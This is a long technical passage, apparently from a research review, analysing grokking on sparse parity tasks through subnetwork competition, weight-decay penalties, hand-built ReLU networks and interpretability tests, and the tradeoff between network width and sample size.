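Merrill and colleagues conclude that grokking arises from competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. The agreement curves establish which neurons produce the predictions at a given checkpoint, because evaluating one group alone removes all the others. Late in training, the predictions survive without the dense group but fail without the sparse one, so the sparse group has replaced the dense one as their source. Competition would also require one group's presence to hold back the other during training. The norm curves show only that one group grew as the other declined, and Merrill and colleagues appropriately call the effect of norm growth on the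 predictions "likely" causal.

The sparse and dense groups could plausibly hold each other back. An example stops contributing to the gradient once y·f(x) reaches 1, whichever neurons produce the output. As long as the dense group produces it, the sparse group gets no gradient from that example. Once the sparse group produces it instead, the gradient no longer restores what the dense group loses to weight decay. But the curves would look much the same if the sparse neurons grew independently of the dense group and the dense group shrank afterwards.

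Experimenters could tell these cases apart by intervening during training, soon after the network has fitted its training set:

- **Freeze the dense neurons** so that they cannot shrink. If the groups compete, the frozen neurons keep supplying the output, the sparse neurons receive little gradient, and generalization comes later or never.
- **Delete the dense neurons.** Competition predicts that the sparse group then grows sooner. Deleting nearly all neurons also raises the loss, so a control run should keep an equally small group of random neurons instead.
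- **Delete the future sparse neurons.** If others take their place after a similar delay, the eventual mechanism does not depend on these particular neurons.
- **Change the weight decay** from this point on. If the fading of the dense group sets the delay, a tenth of the weight decay should make the delay roughly ten times as long.

The first two interventions test competition directly. The third tests whether the sparse group already has a special role before it grows, and the fourth tests only the contribution of weight decay. Merrill and colleagues did vary weight decay, but they did so to check whether the overall pattern persisted.

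*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) reports related interventions on "grokked tickets", sparse subnetworks taken from a network that has already generalized and then trained again. These generalized much faster than the full network. To test whether sparsity was the reason, the researchers pruned other networks to the same sparsity at the start of training, using three established methods and random pruning. The three methods did worse than the unpruned network and in some cases worse than random pruning. Networks with the same initial weight norms as the tickets did not catch up with them either. The tickets' advantage therefore came from the particular set of connections they kept. For Merrill and colleagues' account, this suggests that a low neuron count is a by-product of finding the right neurons, and that forcing the count down would not be enough.

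### What the dense subnetwork does

The early phase of grokking is often called memorization, but Merrill and colleagues doubt that the dense subnetwork only memorizes. Their evidence comes from tasks in which a small transformer learns the results of an arithmetic operation on pairs of numbers. Before grokking, test accuracy was near zero for division but higher for addition, where it matched the share of test questions answerable by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set. The network had apparently learned that addition gives the same result in either order well before it learned to add.

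A network that has found only some of the relevant bits still scores 50% on parity, so test accuracy cannot detect such partial knowledge in the dense subnetwork. Effective sparsity measures only how many neurons the subnetwork uses. A probe for products of two relevant bits, like the one described in the previous section, would be more informative.

### Circuit efficiency

Other explanations of grokking don't require two separate groups of neurons. According to the summary in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025), Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks form memorizing circuits quickly and circuits that generalize well more slowly, and that the generalizing circuits dominate the output once both exist. A circuit is a part of the network that performs one computation. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuits, which are those that produce a large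 output with small weights.

For parity, we can calculate the penalty of one generalizing circuit, defined as half the sum of its squared weights and biases. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias form a vector of length a, and its outgoing weight is v, the best rescaling reduces its penalty to a·|v|. A lookup table for three bits needs eight neurons of the form ReLU(±x₁ ± x₂ ± x₃ − 2), each with a = √7 and an outgoing weight of ±1. Its total penalty is about 21, regardless of the number of training examples. A network that fits the labels through accidental correlations generally needs larger weights as we add training examples, so at some sample size the generalizing circuit must have the smaller penalty.

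One could test whether memorizing or generalizing incurs the smaller penalty at 1,000 examples by training the same network on the same inputs with random labels and measuring the penalty it needs to fit them. One could also continue training a network that has grokked on a much smaller sample. If training favors the circuit that fits the data with the smaller penalty, test accuracy should fall once that circuit is the memorizing one. Competition between groups of neurons does not by itself predict this drop.

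Hu and colleagues saw larger weight norms in their slow runs, which gives the efficiency account some support. The account also agrees with theoretical work by Boursier and colleagues (2025), which *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* summarizes. In that analysis, a network with small weight decay at first trains almost as if it had none. After the network has fitted the data, weight decay slowly moves it towards solutions that still fit the data but have smaller norms.

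### From fixed to learned features

According to the same summary, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a network first fits its training set with hidden-neuron features close to those it started with, and generalizes only after training has changed them. The delay depends on how badly the initial features suit the task and how slowly they change. It appears only when the training set is large enough for useful features to emerge eventually, but small enough for the network to fit without them.

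Merrill and colleagues' setup meets these conditions. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 training examples, the network can fit the training labels using its initial features. But learning a parity from fixed features takes on the order of nᵏ examples, which is 64,000 here, so test accuracy has to stay near 50% until the hidden neurons change.

This account is compatible with a sparse group taking over, since the neurons that change the most could be the ones that grow, but the two accounts differ on the role of weight decay. Kumar and colleagues obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so shrinking norms cannot be necessary in every case. Training without weight decay could test whether they are necessary for sparse parity. If the network still generalizes late, the transition does not require the dense group to decay.

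Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also give an example of grokking without two subnetworks or any change of features. A linear classifier receives two numbers, and the label is the sign of the first. The second has a small variance ε. All training inputs lie away from the boundary between the classes, so a large initial weight on the second number barely affects training accuracy, but it causes errors on test inputs near the boundary. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies this weight by 1 − ηε at each step. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, test error therefore stays high for roughly 10,000 steps after the classifier has fitted its training data. So a late jump in test accuracy is not evidence of competing subnetworks, and showing that they exist requires measurements inside the network.

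### Equalizing the gradient

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob conclude from this example that grokking is slow because gradient descent moves much faster in some directions than in others. Their remedy, egalitarian gradient descent (EGD), makes the speeds equal. The gradient of the hidden layer is a matrix G with one row per neuron and one column per input bit. A singular value decomposition splits G into a sum of separate directions, each multiplied by a strength called its singular value. EGD keeps the directions and sets all nonzero singular values to 1, so each step moves the weights equally far along each direction. A batch of 32 examples yields at most 32 directions with nonzero singular values.

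The tests used three parities and networks of 50 or 100 hidden neurons, trained with hinge loss and weight decay. The table gives the number of epochs until accuracy reached 95%.

| Parity | Plain SGD | EGD | Fewer epochs by a factor of | Less computing time by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400,2) | 7,873 | 109 | 72 | 14.5 |
| (100,3) | 1,784 | 115 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| (50,4) | 5,273 | 254 | 21 | 5 |

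The gain in computing time is smaller because the decomposition makes each epoch take four to six times as long. Approximations that require less compute gave uneven results. For (400,2)-parity, a version that kept 40 directions needed 42 epochs, while one that kept 10 needed 2,586. For (50,4)-parity, the version with 40 directions never reached 95%, and neither did a simpler method that only rescales the columns of G.

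These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that generalization has to wait for the dense group to fade. Both methods used the same learning rate and weight decay, so neurons that only decay would take as long to fade under EGD as under SGD. It seems more likely that generalization waits for the useful weights to grow, and that EGD speeds up this growth by strengthening weak directions in the gradient.

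EGD could also work by preventing the dense solution from settling. SGD's updates become small when the loss is small, but under EGD any nonzero gradient produces a full-sized update, which may keep disturbing a solution that depends on many small contributions. Tracking the norms of the two groups under EGD would help decide between these explanations. If no dense group ever formed, EGD would have avoided the competition, and we could infer little from its speed about how the competition normally ends.

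### Enforcing sparsity and balanced activity

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (August 2026) adds seven mechanisms to the network of Merrill and colleagues and tests them in different combinations. Two account for most of the improvement. Structural plasticity keeps only the 35% of incoming connections with the largest weights (14,000 of 40,000) and updates the selection every ten epochs. Homeostasis gives each neuron a threshold that rises when the neuron is active on more than 12% of inputs and falls when it is active on fewer.

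| Mechanisms switched on | Average epoch of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis | 69 |
| Structural plasticity | 43 |
| Both | 22 |
| All seven | 18 |

With both mechanisms, the network also fitted its training set sooner, at epoch 19 instead of 70, and the delay between fitting and generalizing shrank from 67 epochs to 3. The averages include only runs that reached perfect test accuracy, so they could make a configuration look better than it was if some of its runs failed. In additional tests with the Adam optimizer, the network usually generalized worse, and sometimes it did not generalize within the period tested.

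Structural plasticity directly changes a network's sparsity, and it more than halves the time to generalize. This seems to contradict the pruning experiments in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, where sparsity alone did not help. The timing of the pruning may explain the difference. At the start of training, there is little information about which connections to prune, whereas structural plasticity selects connections by weights that training has already shaped. As weights on the relevant bits grow, structural plasticity removes more and more of the connections to irrelevant bits. But it removes individual connections, not whole neurons, so it does not show that a dense group of neurons was holding back a sparse one.

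Homeostasis may have succeeded partly because its target of 12% activity happens to suit a lookup table for three bits, in which a neuron that responds to one of the eight combinations of relevant bits is active on 12.5% of inputs. That share would be 25% for two relevant bits and 6.25% for four. Repeating the experiment with k = 2 and k = 4 and the same target would show whether homeostasis helps in general or only when the target is close to this share.

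The best configurations ended with active subnetworks of about seven neurons, consistent with Merrill and colleagues' result. But one combination, with gain modulation and homeostasis off, reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 36 with an average active subnetwork of 24 neurons. A few runs that failed to generalize could have raised that average. If they did not, the network can generalize without becoming as sparse as the original experiment suggested, and effective sparsity would be a less reliable sign of the transition.

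### Designing a task with two solutions

A single training run that groks produces two checkpoints that both fit every training label, but only the later one has learned the rule. They share the same starting weights and training data, so most of the usual differences between networks are absent. This makes the pair a demanding test for reverse-engineering methods. Given only the two checkpoints and the training inputs, a method should identify the one that generalizes and explain why. Effective sparsity is already enough to identify it in the setting of Merrill and colleagues, so a more elaborate method should at least do the same and also find the relevant bits.

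A boolean task allows both solutions only if the network is large enough to fit the sample without learning the rule, and the sample determines the rule without making it easy to detect in the early gradients. Partial solutions should also score near chance, as they do in parity. Otherwise, test accuracy rises gradually, leaving no clear point for comparing the two networks.

The interventions that could establish competition all take place between fitting and generalization, so experiments need checkpoints frequent enough to restart training in that period. Because S is known, the experimenter can pick out neurons by their weights on the relevant bits while the network is still dense, rather than by their final norms. Choosing the groups this way in advance, then freezing or deleting them in new runs, would test Merrill and colleagues' account more directly than any published experiment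 on speeding up grokking.

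## What the trained subnetwork computes

In five runs on (40,3)-parity, Merrill and colleagues found active subnetworks of 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Three bits can form eight patterns, so a network with eight neurons could give each pattern its own neuron. This resembles disjunctive normal form (DNF), which defines a boolean function by listing the input patterns that make it true. They also constructed a six-neuron variant and, based only on the subnetwork sizes, speculate that their trained networks always implement one of these two designs.

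### Three networks for one rule

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the relevant bits. The networks below have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, no bias on the output and no weights on irrelevant bits.

The pattern matcher is a lookup table like the one in the previous section, with one neuron for each of the eight patterns. The neuron for the pattern (s₁, s₂, s₃) is

ReLU(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 1).

Each neuron outputs 2 on its own pattern and 0 on all the others. Its outgoing weight is ½ or −½, with the same sign as s₁s₂s₃, so the network outputs exactly the label. For k bits, this design needs 2ᵏ neurons.

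The six-neuron variant keeps a detector for each of the four patterns with label +1. It covers the other four patterns with only two neurons:

A = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9)
B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9)

Because of the large weight on x₃, A can be active only when x₃ = +1 and B only when x₃ = −1. Both have an outgoing weight of −1. The four detectors each have a bias of −2, so they output 1 on a match, and an outgoing weight of 10. A and B are each active on one pattern where they should be inactive, but the matching detector adds +10 there, which outweighs their negative contribution.

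| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Label | A | B | Matching detector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| +, +, − | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| +, −, + | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +, −, − | +1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| −, +, + | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −, +, − | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| −, −, + | +1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| −, −, − | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The third network is a counter. It uses only the sum X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which determines how many of the bits are −1:

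f = 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1).

The constant 1 comes from a fourth neuron, with a bias of 1 and no incoming weights.

| X | ReLU(X − 1) | ReLU(X + 1) | ReLU(−X − 1) | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | +1 |

Singh and colleagues give a similar construction with smooth neurons. It uses k + 1 neurons that receive only the sum of the bits as input, and it can represent a parity of k bits or any other function of that sum. The ReLU counter has the same flexibility. For example, with different outgoing weights, its hidden neurons compute the majority vote as ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(X − 1) − 1.

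An anonymous reviewer suggested the counter to Merrill and colleagues, who report that their networks do not appear to find it.

### Why the number of neurons is weak evidence

A network could implement a literal DNF of three-bit parity with five neurons instead of eight. The DNF of an n-bit parity has 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns (*Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks*, 2019), which is four for three bits. The network could have one detector for each of the four patterns with label +1, and a constant neuron that makes the output −1 when no detector fires. None of the five runs produced a network of this size.

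Six neurons could also form a counter. *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2022) describes a parity network that takes the number of ones as its input, outputs 1 or 0 instead of +1 or −1, and has three ReLU neurons for each even number in the range. For three bits, the even numbers are 0 and 2, so the network has six neurons. A simpler way to enlarge a counter is to replace a neuron that has an outgoing weight of 2 with two copies that have outgoing weights of 1, which leaves the computation unchanged. Copying neurons can turn the four-neuron counter into one with six or eight.

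Merrill and colleagues' extraction procedure also makes the four-neuron counter harder to detect. It ranks neurons by their incoming weights, and the constant neuron has none, so that neuron comes last. Without it, the other three neurons output 0 whenever the label is +1. The procedure would therefore keep adding neurons and report a number well above four, possibly the full 1,000. This makes the failure to observe a four-neuron subnetwork weaker evidence against counters than it seems. But the procedure's bias doesn't show that training found counters, because a counter can work without the constant neuron, as the next calculation shows.

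The growth of the subnetwork's size with k would be better evidence of whether it matches patterns or counts than its size at k = 3. A pattern matcher needs 16 neurons for four bits and 32 for five, while a counter can work with five neurons for four bits and six for five. Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on (40,4)-parity, but they interpret the sizes only for three bits.

### What weight decay prefers

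If weight decay makes the network sparse, it might also determine which mechanism survives. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise answer for networks with the activation function zᵏ and no biases. With very weak regularization, the best solution is the one with the largest margin, meaning the largest lead of the correct class over the wrong one for a given total size of the weights. The paper proves that if the network has at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, every neuron in use in such a solution has weights of equal size on the k relevant bits and no weight on the others. In a network trained on (10,4)-parity, the largest neurons had this form and the margin approached the predicted value.

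For three bits, four neurons of this kind are enough:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ + (x₁ − x₂ − x₃)³ = 24x₁x₂x₃.

Every neuron in this network responds to all eight patterns, and the unwanted terms cancel. The network is neither a pattern matcher nor a counter. The theorem doesn't directly apply to Merrill and colleagues' networks because it assumes a special activation function and a norm chosen to fit it, instead of ordinary weight decay.

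For three-bit parity and ReLU neurons with ordinary weight decay, a lower bound on the network's penalty can be worked out by hand. As in the previous section, a neuron's penalty is a·|v|, where a is the length of its vector of incoming weights and bias, and v is its outgoing weight. If a neuron has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the relevant bits and a bias b, then the total of its output times the label over the eight patterns has absolute value at most twice the smallest of |w₁|, |w₂|, |w₃| and |b|. The length a is at least twice that smallest value, so the total is at most a. After scaling by v, the neuron therefore adds at most its own penalty, a·|v|, to the network's total. A network that outputs at least 1 with the correct sign on all eight patterns has a total of at least 8, so its penalty must be at least 8. Weights on irrelevant bits don't lower this bound.

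The pattern matcher reaches it exactly. Each neuron has a = 2 and |v| = ½, and there are eight of them. (The lookup table in the previous section had a penalty of about 21 because its biases were −2 instead of −1.) But a four-neuron counter without a constant neuron reaches it too:

½·ReLU(1 − X) − ½·ReLU(X + 1) + 1½·ReLU(X − 1) − 1½·ReLU(−X − 1).

A hybrid with six neurons also computes the parity. Two of them, −½·ReLU(X + 1) and 1½·ReLU(X − 1), handle the patterns with at most one −1, and the other four each detect one of the remaining patterns.

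Weight decay therefore penalizes counting and pattern matching equally. The two sizes that Merrill and colleagues observed, six and eight neurons, both occur among the solutions with the lowest penalty, but the six-neuron solution is partly a counter. Mixtures also have this penalty. For example, the average of the pattern matcher and the four-neuron counter has ten different neurons, computes parity and has a penalty of 8. A trained network may therefore use both mechanisms at once. Training may not reach any of these solutions exactly, and the starting weights or the noise in SGD could still bias it towards one of them.

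Proofs that training succeeds on sparse parity tend to rely on neurons that count the relevant bits. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), the trained neurons approximate ReLUs of the sum of these bits, and the proof by Barak and colleagues also relies on neurons that respond to this sum. The proofs show only that such neurons are sufficient, so they don't establish what an ordinary training run will use.

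### Tests that separate the mechanisms

The signs of the incoming weights help distinguish a pattern matcher from a counter. In a pattern matcher, the weights on the relevant bits have all eight combinations of signs, once each. In a counter, every neuron has the same combination or its exact opposite. That combination doesn't have to be (+, +, +), since a network can also use x₁ − x₂ + x₃ as its count and reverse the output. The biases help too. They are all negative in the pattern matcher above, while the four-neuron counter without a constant neuron has two positive and two negative biases.

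Next, one can record each neuron's activation on the eight patterns, averaged over many settings of the irrelevant bits. Noting which patterns activate a neuron isn't enough, because the counter's ReLU(X − 1) is active only on (+, +, +), just like a pattern detector. The informative neuron is ReLU(X + 1), which outputs 4 on (+, +, +), 2 on each of the three patterns with a single −1, and 0 on the other four.

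*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* includes a specialization measure that could help distinguish pattern detectors from neurons such as ReLU(X + 1). A neuron scores 1 if it is active only on inputs with one label, and 0 if it is equally active on both labels. By that formula, every pattern detector scores 1 and ReLU(X + 1) scores about 0.03. However, the study averages the measure over all 1,000 hidden neurons, most of which have little effect on the predictions. Averaging over the active subnetwork alone would be more useful.

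Removing neurons provides a stronger test, because each candidate predicts specific errors before the experiment takes place. Suppose we delete ReLU(X + 1) from the four-neuron counter with the constant neuron. What remains is

1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(−X − 1),

which gives −1, 1, 1 and 5 for X = −3, −1, 1 and 3. The output is now wrong for X = 1, so the network misclassifies the three patterns with a single −1 and no others. Accuracy falls to 62.5%. In the pattern matcher, deleting any neuron changes the output on only one pattern, where it becomes 0. Even if we count that as an error, accuracy is still 87.5%.

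| Network | Deleted neuron | Patterns with a wrong output | Patterns with an output of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | Any | 0 | 1 |
| Six-neuron variant | A or B | 0 | 2 |
| Six-neuron variant | One of the four detectors | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Counter | ReLU(X + 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Counter | ReLU(X − 1) or ReLU(−X − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Counter | Constant | 0 | 4 |

On 100 test inputs, the expected number of errors is about 37 for the counter without ReLU(X + 1) and at most about 12 for the pattern matcher, so chance would rarely hide the difference. The location of the errors distinguishes the two even better than their number. In a trained network, several neurons may be near copies of one another, and deleting only one of them would do little. An experimenter should therefore group neurons whose incoming weights and biases are proportional and delete each group together. Where the table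 shows an output of 0, the small neurons left over from training will determine the sign.

Swapping activations tests whether the hidden layer distinguishes two inputs. We run the network on both inputs, copy the activations of some neurons from one run to the other, and compare the new output with the one we would expect from the candidate mechanism. The patterns (+, +, −) and (+, −, +) both have X = 1. In the counter, every neuron has the same activation on both, so no swap between them can change the output. In the pattern matcher, the neuron for (+, −, +) is inactive on (+, +, −). If we copy its zero activation into the run on (+, −, +), the output changes from −1 to 0.

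Deeper networks can compute parity another way. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) compares a layer that has one neuron per pattern to a chain of small XOR networks, in which the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the number of bits. (XOR, the exclusive or, is the parity of two bits.) The chain would compute products like x₁x₂ along the way. To test whether a trained network does the same, one could replace the activations that represent x₁x₂ with those from an input on which the product has the opposite sign, which should reverse the output if it does.

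### Reading a formula from the weights

Researchers have applied some of these methods to other small boolean tasks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look mainly at the signs of weights and biases and do not need to record activations. Their introductory example has 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and a single output. The rule pairs the inputs at random and is true if both inputs in at least one pair are true, which makes it an OR of eight ANDs. They trained the network on 30,000 random inputs, half of which satisfied the rule.

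The trained network used several neurons for each pair and most neurons for several pairs, although its 16 neurons were enough to give each of the eight pairs its own. One pair had positive weights on six neurons, and one of those neurons also responded to three other pairs. Among the neurons with positive outgoing weights, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical incoming weights, so both had to be present to overcome the negative bias. The neurons with negative outgoing weights behaved more like an XOR and provided evidence against the formula when only one input of a pair was present.

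Adler and colleagues could often recover the whole formula from the first-layer weights alone. They matched each input with the one whose weights, in absolute value, correlated most strongly with its own. They tested this method on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training set size, and it almost always succeeded when the network had seen enough data to generalize.

For sparse parity, a similar analysis should find the relevant bits, because their weights are much larger than the others. It would not tell a pattern matcher from a counter, because taking absolute values removes the signs that distinguish them. Recovering the formula also doesn't reveal the mechanism. In the AND task, the formula doesn't show that neurons are shared or that some of them collect evidence against it, and these findings are more informative than the formula.

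Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds shared neurons because solutions with shared neurons far outnumber those with one neuron per pair. The same could be true of parity, where the smallest network need not be the easiest to find. *QuasiNet* (2024) reports that no known ordinary network with one hidden layer of two neurons learns XOR in every run, although two are enough to represent it.

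### How many explanations fit a trained network

Even for a network that computes XOR, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained perceptrons small enough for every possible explanation to be listed. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They searched for explanations in two ways.

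In the first search, they ran every subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each one, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per subnetwork.

The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, Méloux and colleagues swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the network's output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms had assignments of steps to neurons that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

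They then repeated the searches on many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the width grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labeled subnetwork in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid assignment in the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not make the explanation unique.

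Some of this ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to represent a true-or-false value. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we treat both 1 and 2 as true, and AND if we treat only 2 as true. Both labels fit the activations, but describing the output as "the number of true inputs" avoids having to choose. In the parity counter, ReLU(X + 1) could likewise be labeled a majority vote or an AND of three bits. The count of working subnetworks presumably also includes many that differ only in neurons that don't affect the answer.

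The result for swaps is harder to dismiss, because experimenters often treat a perfect score on such a test as strong evidence for an algorithm, and two different algorithms achieved perfect scores in the same network. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an otherwise valid one. They note that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. For other purposes, they suggest stricter causal criteria that would also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, or combining several independent tests.

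For three-bit parity, telling the pattern matcher from the counter is more feasible than these numbers suggest, because the two would make different errors after the same kind of deletion. Merrill and colleagues did not run such tests, and neither Morwani and colleagues' theorem nor their trained network covers these ReLU networks. It is therefore still unknown what the subnetworks compute internally, although the rule that determines the label is known.

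### Choosing a rule whose mechanisms differ

Two relevant bits are too few for this purpose. The network from the first section for the parity of two bits, here called x₁ and x₂, is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1.

The two-bit subnetwork is a counter, because it computes the label from a sum. It is also a list of the two patterns with label +1, because its first neuron is active only on (+, +) and its second only on (−, −). No experiment can decide between these descriptions, because they describe the same network. With three bits, several patterns share the same sum, so the two descriptions are no longer equivalent. A parity testbed should therefore have at least three relevant bits if the aim is to find out how a network computes its answer.

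Before training, the designer of a boolean task can write down the weights of several networks that compute the rule, including mixtures, and work out how each deletion and swap would affect them. If the predictions are the same for every network, the task is unsuitable, however well networks learn it. These hand-built networks can also serve as a control, since their mechanisms are known. One could hide a pattern matcher and a counter among hundreds of small random neurons and test whether a reverse-engineering method can distinguish them. If it can't, there is little reason to trust its results on a trained network.

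## How data, width and architecture change the outcome

Whether training finds a given parity depends on n, k, the number of examples, the network's width and starting weights, and the number of training steps. Training and test accuracy together distinguish the possible outcomes. If both stay near 50%, training has failed. If only training accuracy rises, the network has overfitted, though it may still generalize later. If both rise together, the network has learned the rule without first memorizing the training examples.

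### A grid of sample sizes and widths

Edelman and colleagues mapped these outcomes for two-layer ReLU networks. They varied the training set from 100 to 1 million examples and the width from 10 to 100,000, for k = 3 and k = 4 and for six values of n from 50 to 300. For each combination they trained 50 networks for up to 100,000 steps, with batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. A run succeeded if its error on 10,000 new inputs fell to 10% or below, which is impossible for a network that has found only some of the relevant bits. A run took about ten seconds on average, so the experiment is easy to repeat on a smaller scale.

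Wide networks learned from samples that were far too small for narrow ones. At some sample sizes, increasing only the width raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. On (100,4)-parity, which has 3.9 million candidate sets, networks at two of the widths reached success rates of 98% and 96% with 2,000 examples. More neurons never lowered the success rate by more than chance variation would explain. Classical bounds on overfitting would predict that wider networks do worse, because they can memorize more labels.

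More examples did not help as consistently. Near the smallest sample size that worked, networks generalized late and needed many more steps. At some widths, runs began to succeed as the sample grew, failed at larger samples, then succeeded again at the largest samples and in online training. These later failures disappeared in wider networks, and the sample sizes at which they occurred depended on the weight decay. Edelman and colleagues do not try to explain them. Every run had the same maximum number of steps, so changing the sample size also changed how often a run could repeat each example. A run that uses all its steps goes through 1,000 examples 3,200 times, but through 1 million examples only about three times.

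### Neurons that start with the right inputs

Edelman and colleagues attribute the benefit of width to luck in the starting weights. Their clearest case is sparse initialization, in which each hidden neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. Training can then change all the weights. In their experiments, s = 2 worked best, for reasons they do not fully understand.

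A short calculation for k = 3 suggests one reason. Suppose a neuron starts with weights on two relevant bits, x₁ and x₂, and a small negative bias. It is active only when both bits are +1, which happens on a quarter of all inputs. The label times the missing relevant bit, x₃, is x₁x₂, which equals +1 whenever the neuron is active, so the gradient on x₃ has size ¼. The gradient on every irrelevant bit is zero. With 100 examples, the standard error of each gradient entry is 0.05, so x₃ already stands out from the irrelevant bits. By comparison, the all-ones neuron with 51 inputs and a bias of −6 had a gradient of only 0.0047 on relevant bits.

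Such neurons are rare because only 3 of the possible input pairs consist of two relevant bits. The table gives the expected number of these neurons in a network.

| n | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 | Width 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 24 | 245 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

Edelman and colleagues prove two general versions of this tradeoff between width and data, both for even k. The widths and sample sizes below omit constant and logarithmic factors.

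| Starting inputs per neuron | What makes a neuron lucky | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| s larger than k | Its inputs include all k relevant bits | (n/s)ᵏ | n²·(s/k)^(k−1) |
| s smaller than k | All its inputs are relevant bits | (n/k)ˢ | (n/k)^(k−s−1) |

When s is larger than k, a lucky neuron works like the all-ones neuron but with s inputs instead of n, so its gradient signal is stronger. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 is lucky, and the number of examples needed to find S in its gradient falls by a factor of about 125. The theorem's additional factor of n² keeps the combined error of the irrelevant weights small. This factor disappears if training sets small gradient entries to zero, as in the method of Kou and colleagues.

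When s is smaller than k, a neuron that happens to start on relevant bits can learn the missing ones from far fewer examples. Suppose k = 4 and a neuron starts on two of the relevant bits. If all its other weights were exactly 0, the population gradient on the two missing bits would be zero. The theorem therefore gives the other inputs a tiny positive weight, which matters only when the two main bits cancel. This happens on half of all inputs, and the majority of the other bits then decides whether the neuron is active. The gradient on the missing bits now depends on a majority coefficient of order 1 instead of order 3. For n = 53, the gradient's size is 0.028, and the standard error falls to half the gap at a batch of about 2,600, whereas the all-ones neuron needed about 1.7 million examples for almost the same n.

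This second theorem guarantees that, after a single gradient step, the network contains a subnetwork that approximately computes the parity. It does not guarantee that further training will remove the unlucky neurons.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that particular neurons matter. Edelman and colleagues trained a network of width 100 on (50,5)-parity, with two starting inputs per neuron and fresh batches. They kept the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. They learned quickly, even with different random batches, while most groups of five newly initialized neurons did not. It would be useful to know whether the five had started with more relevant bits than average, as the explanation predicts.

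Ordinary initialization gives every input some random weight, so no neuron starts with only two inputs, but some neurons will by chance have larger weights on the relevant bits. In the grid, width helped networks with ordinary initialization in the same way, although, as in online training, there is no proof for this case. When n was too large for ordinary initialization to work, sparse initialization extended the range in which networks learned.

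### Why extra width stops shortening online training

In 2022, Barak and colleagues found that width has a limited effect when every batch is freshly sampled. On (40,3)-parity, the number of steps to success levelled off as the network became wider.

The two results are compatible because different things limit training in the two settings. With a fixed sample, a neuron whose signal is weaker than the sample's accidental correlations may never learn the relevant bits, so one lucky neuron can determine whether the network learns at all. In online training, an ordinary neuron can eventually learn those bits, so a lucky one mainly speeds up training.

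Widening the network can save only so much time, because even the neuron with the largest head start needs many steps to build up its weights. Once a network contains some fast neurons, doubling the width adds more of them but few that are much faster. If head starts were normally distributed, for example, the largest among 10,000 neurons would be only about a fifth larger than the largest among 1,000.

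Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks needed fewer training steps on fixed samples. The reduction should be greatest near the smallest workable sample size, where narrow networks generalize very late or not at all.

### Finding a parity takes more than representing it

Lucky neurons help only if they differ from the others, so Singh and colleagues measure effective width instead of counting neurons. Effective width is the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums come within a tolerated error δ of every hidden neuron's output. They measure this error as the total outgoing weight a network of the same kind would need to produce the difference between the output and its approximation.

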